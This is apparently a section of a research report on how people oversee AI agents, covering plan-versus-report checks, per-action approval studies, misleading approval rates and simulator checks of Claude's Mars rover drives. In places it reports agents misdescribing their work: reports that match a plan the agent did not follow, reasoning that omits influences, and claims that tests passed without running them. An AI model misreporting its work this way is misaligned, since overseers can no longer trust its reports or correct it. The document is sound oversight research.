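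Comparing an agent's report with its plan is an unreliable way to find problems. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match what they had done. The further they departed from their plans, the more the sequence of actions in their reports resembled the plan instead (correlation 0.55). A developer who sees that the report matches the plan may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent followed it. To check, she has to look at the record of actions, which is kept by the surrounding software rather than written by the language model.

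Some agents also show the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can omit factors that influenced the answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes their written reasoning a less complete guide to what they do.

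### Approving actions one at a time

A user can approve risky actions as they come up instead of checking everything at the end. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. It always requests approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Some actions, such as clicking a button, may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether to request approval.

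The 12 people in the Magentic-UI study disagreed about how often the software should ask for approval. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more requests than were strictly needed. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of only approving or rejecting an action.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the 124 participants who supervised the agent's actions completed 744 tasks. Before the agent carried out an action, they replaced it with one of their own 445 times and sent it back with comments 91 times, or about seven interventions for every ten tasks. Some of these were probably unavoidable, because the model often failed to propose a usable action. These participants were clearly not approving everything automatically, yet supervision alone did not improve the overall results (53 per cent correct, compared with 54 per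 cent for those who only watched).

An approval rate alone does not show whether oversight works. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, and a user should refuse five of them. One user refuses those five. Another approves them and refuses five harmless requests instead. Both users have an approval rate of 95 per cent, but the first prevented every bad action and the second prevented none. An evaluator can tell them apart only by knowing which requests were bad.

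The approval rate also depends on what the software asks about. If 60 of the first user's 100 requests were for adding items to a cart and the software stopped asking about those, she would approve 35 of the remaining 40. Her approval rate would fall to 88 per cent even though her judgement had not changed.

Bad requests may also be too rare to affect the approval rate much. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, only 0.3 per cent of actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders. If an agent asked permission for every action, a developer who refused all of these commands would still approve 99.7 per cent of requests, almost the same as a developer who approved everything without reading it.

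Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests can burden people, and that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They suggest letting users limit an agent's resources, tools and task scope in advance. The agent would then make fewer requests, but the user would be approving a rule instead of an action, and people in the experiments with formal rules often overlooked what a rule allowed. A simple limit, such as a spending cap, is probably safer than a complicated one.

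Software could also account for how busy the person is. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for sailors on a submarine who review security alerts and an AI system's reasons for them. The software would estimate a sailor's workload from data that the vessel already records, such as its depth, the number of ships nearby and how often it has changed course. At busy times it would handle low-risk alerts itself and show only the most important step of the reasoning for others. It would keep the hidden alerts for later inspection and sometimes require the sailor to review one anyway, to keep her in practice. Conklin and colleagues have not tested this on anyone, and describe the link between the vessel's data and the quality of people's reviews as a hypothesis.

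### Automated checks on the Mars drives

The two drives that Claude planned for Perseverance in December 2025 were reviewed much more strictly than most agents' work. According to NASA, the review included a simulator check of more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

Doing that check by hand, at one second per variable, would have taken a person 139 hours without a break. With a simulator, engineers can set acceptable limits for the variables and look only at those that exceed them. They can also change a waypoint and run the check again to see whether the new route stays within the limits, without tracing every consequence themselves.

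The engineers still have to decide whether the simulation represents Mars well enough. A simulator can predict how the rover will move over the terrain in its model, but it cannot account for a sand ripple that the model leaves out. If the simulator's map lacked the ripples in the engineers' ground-level photographs, even a perfect result for all 500,000 variables would not have shown that the route needed to be divided more finely beside the ripples.

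The simulation also does not show why Claude chose the route. The engineers could establish that the commands were safe without knowing whether Claude had considered a shorter route or why it had rejected one. This may not matter for a single drive, where a safe and reasonably short route is good enough. It matters more if the engineers want to predict how Claude will plan the next drive over different ground, because two successful routes are little help in predicting where its judgement might fail.

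Claude's route was also easier to check than the plans of most agents, because it was complete before the rover moved. A simulator cannot test actions that a web agent will choose only after seeing the next page. Coding is more like the Mars drives, since a developer can test the finished code before anyone uses it. She should check the testing software's own output, because an agent can report that all tests passed without having run any.
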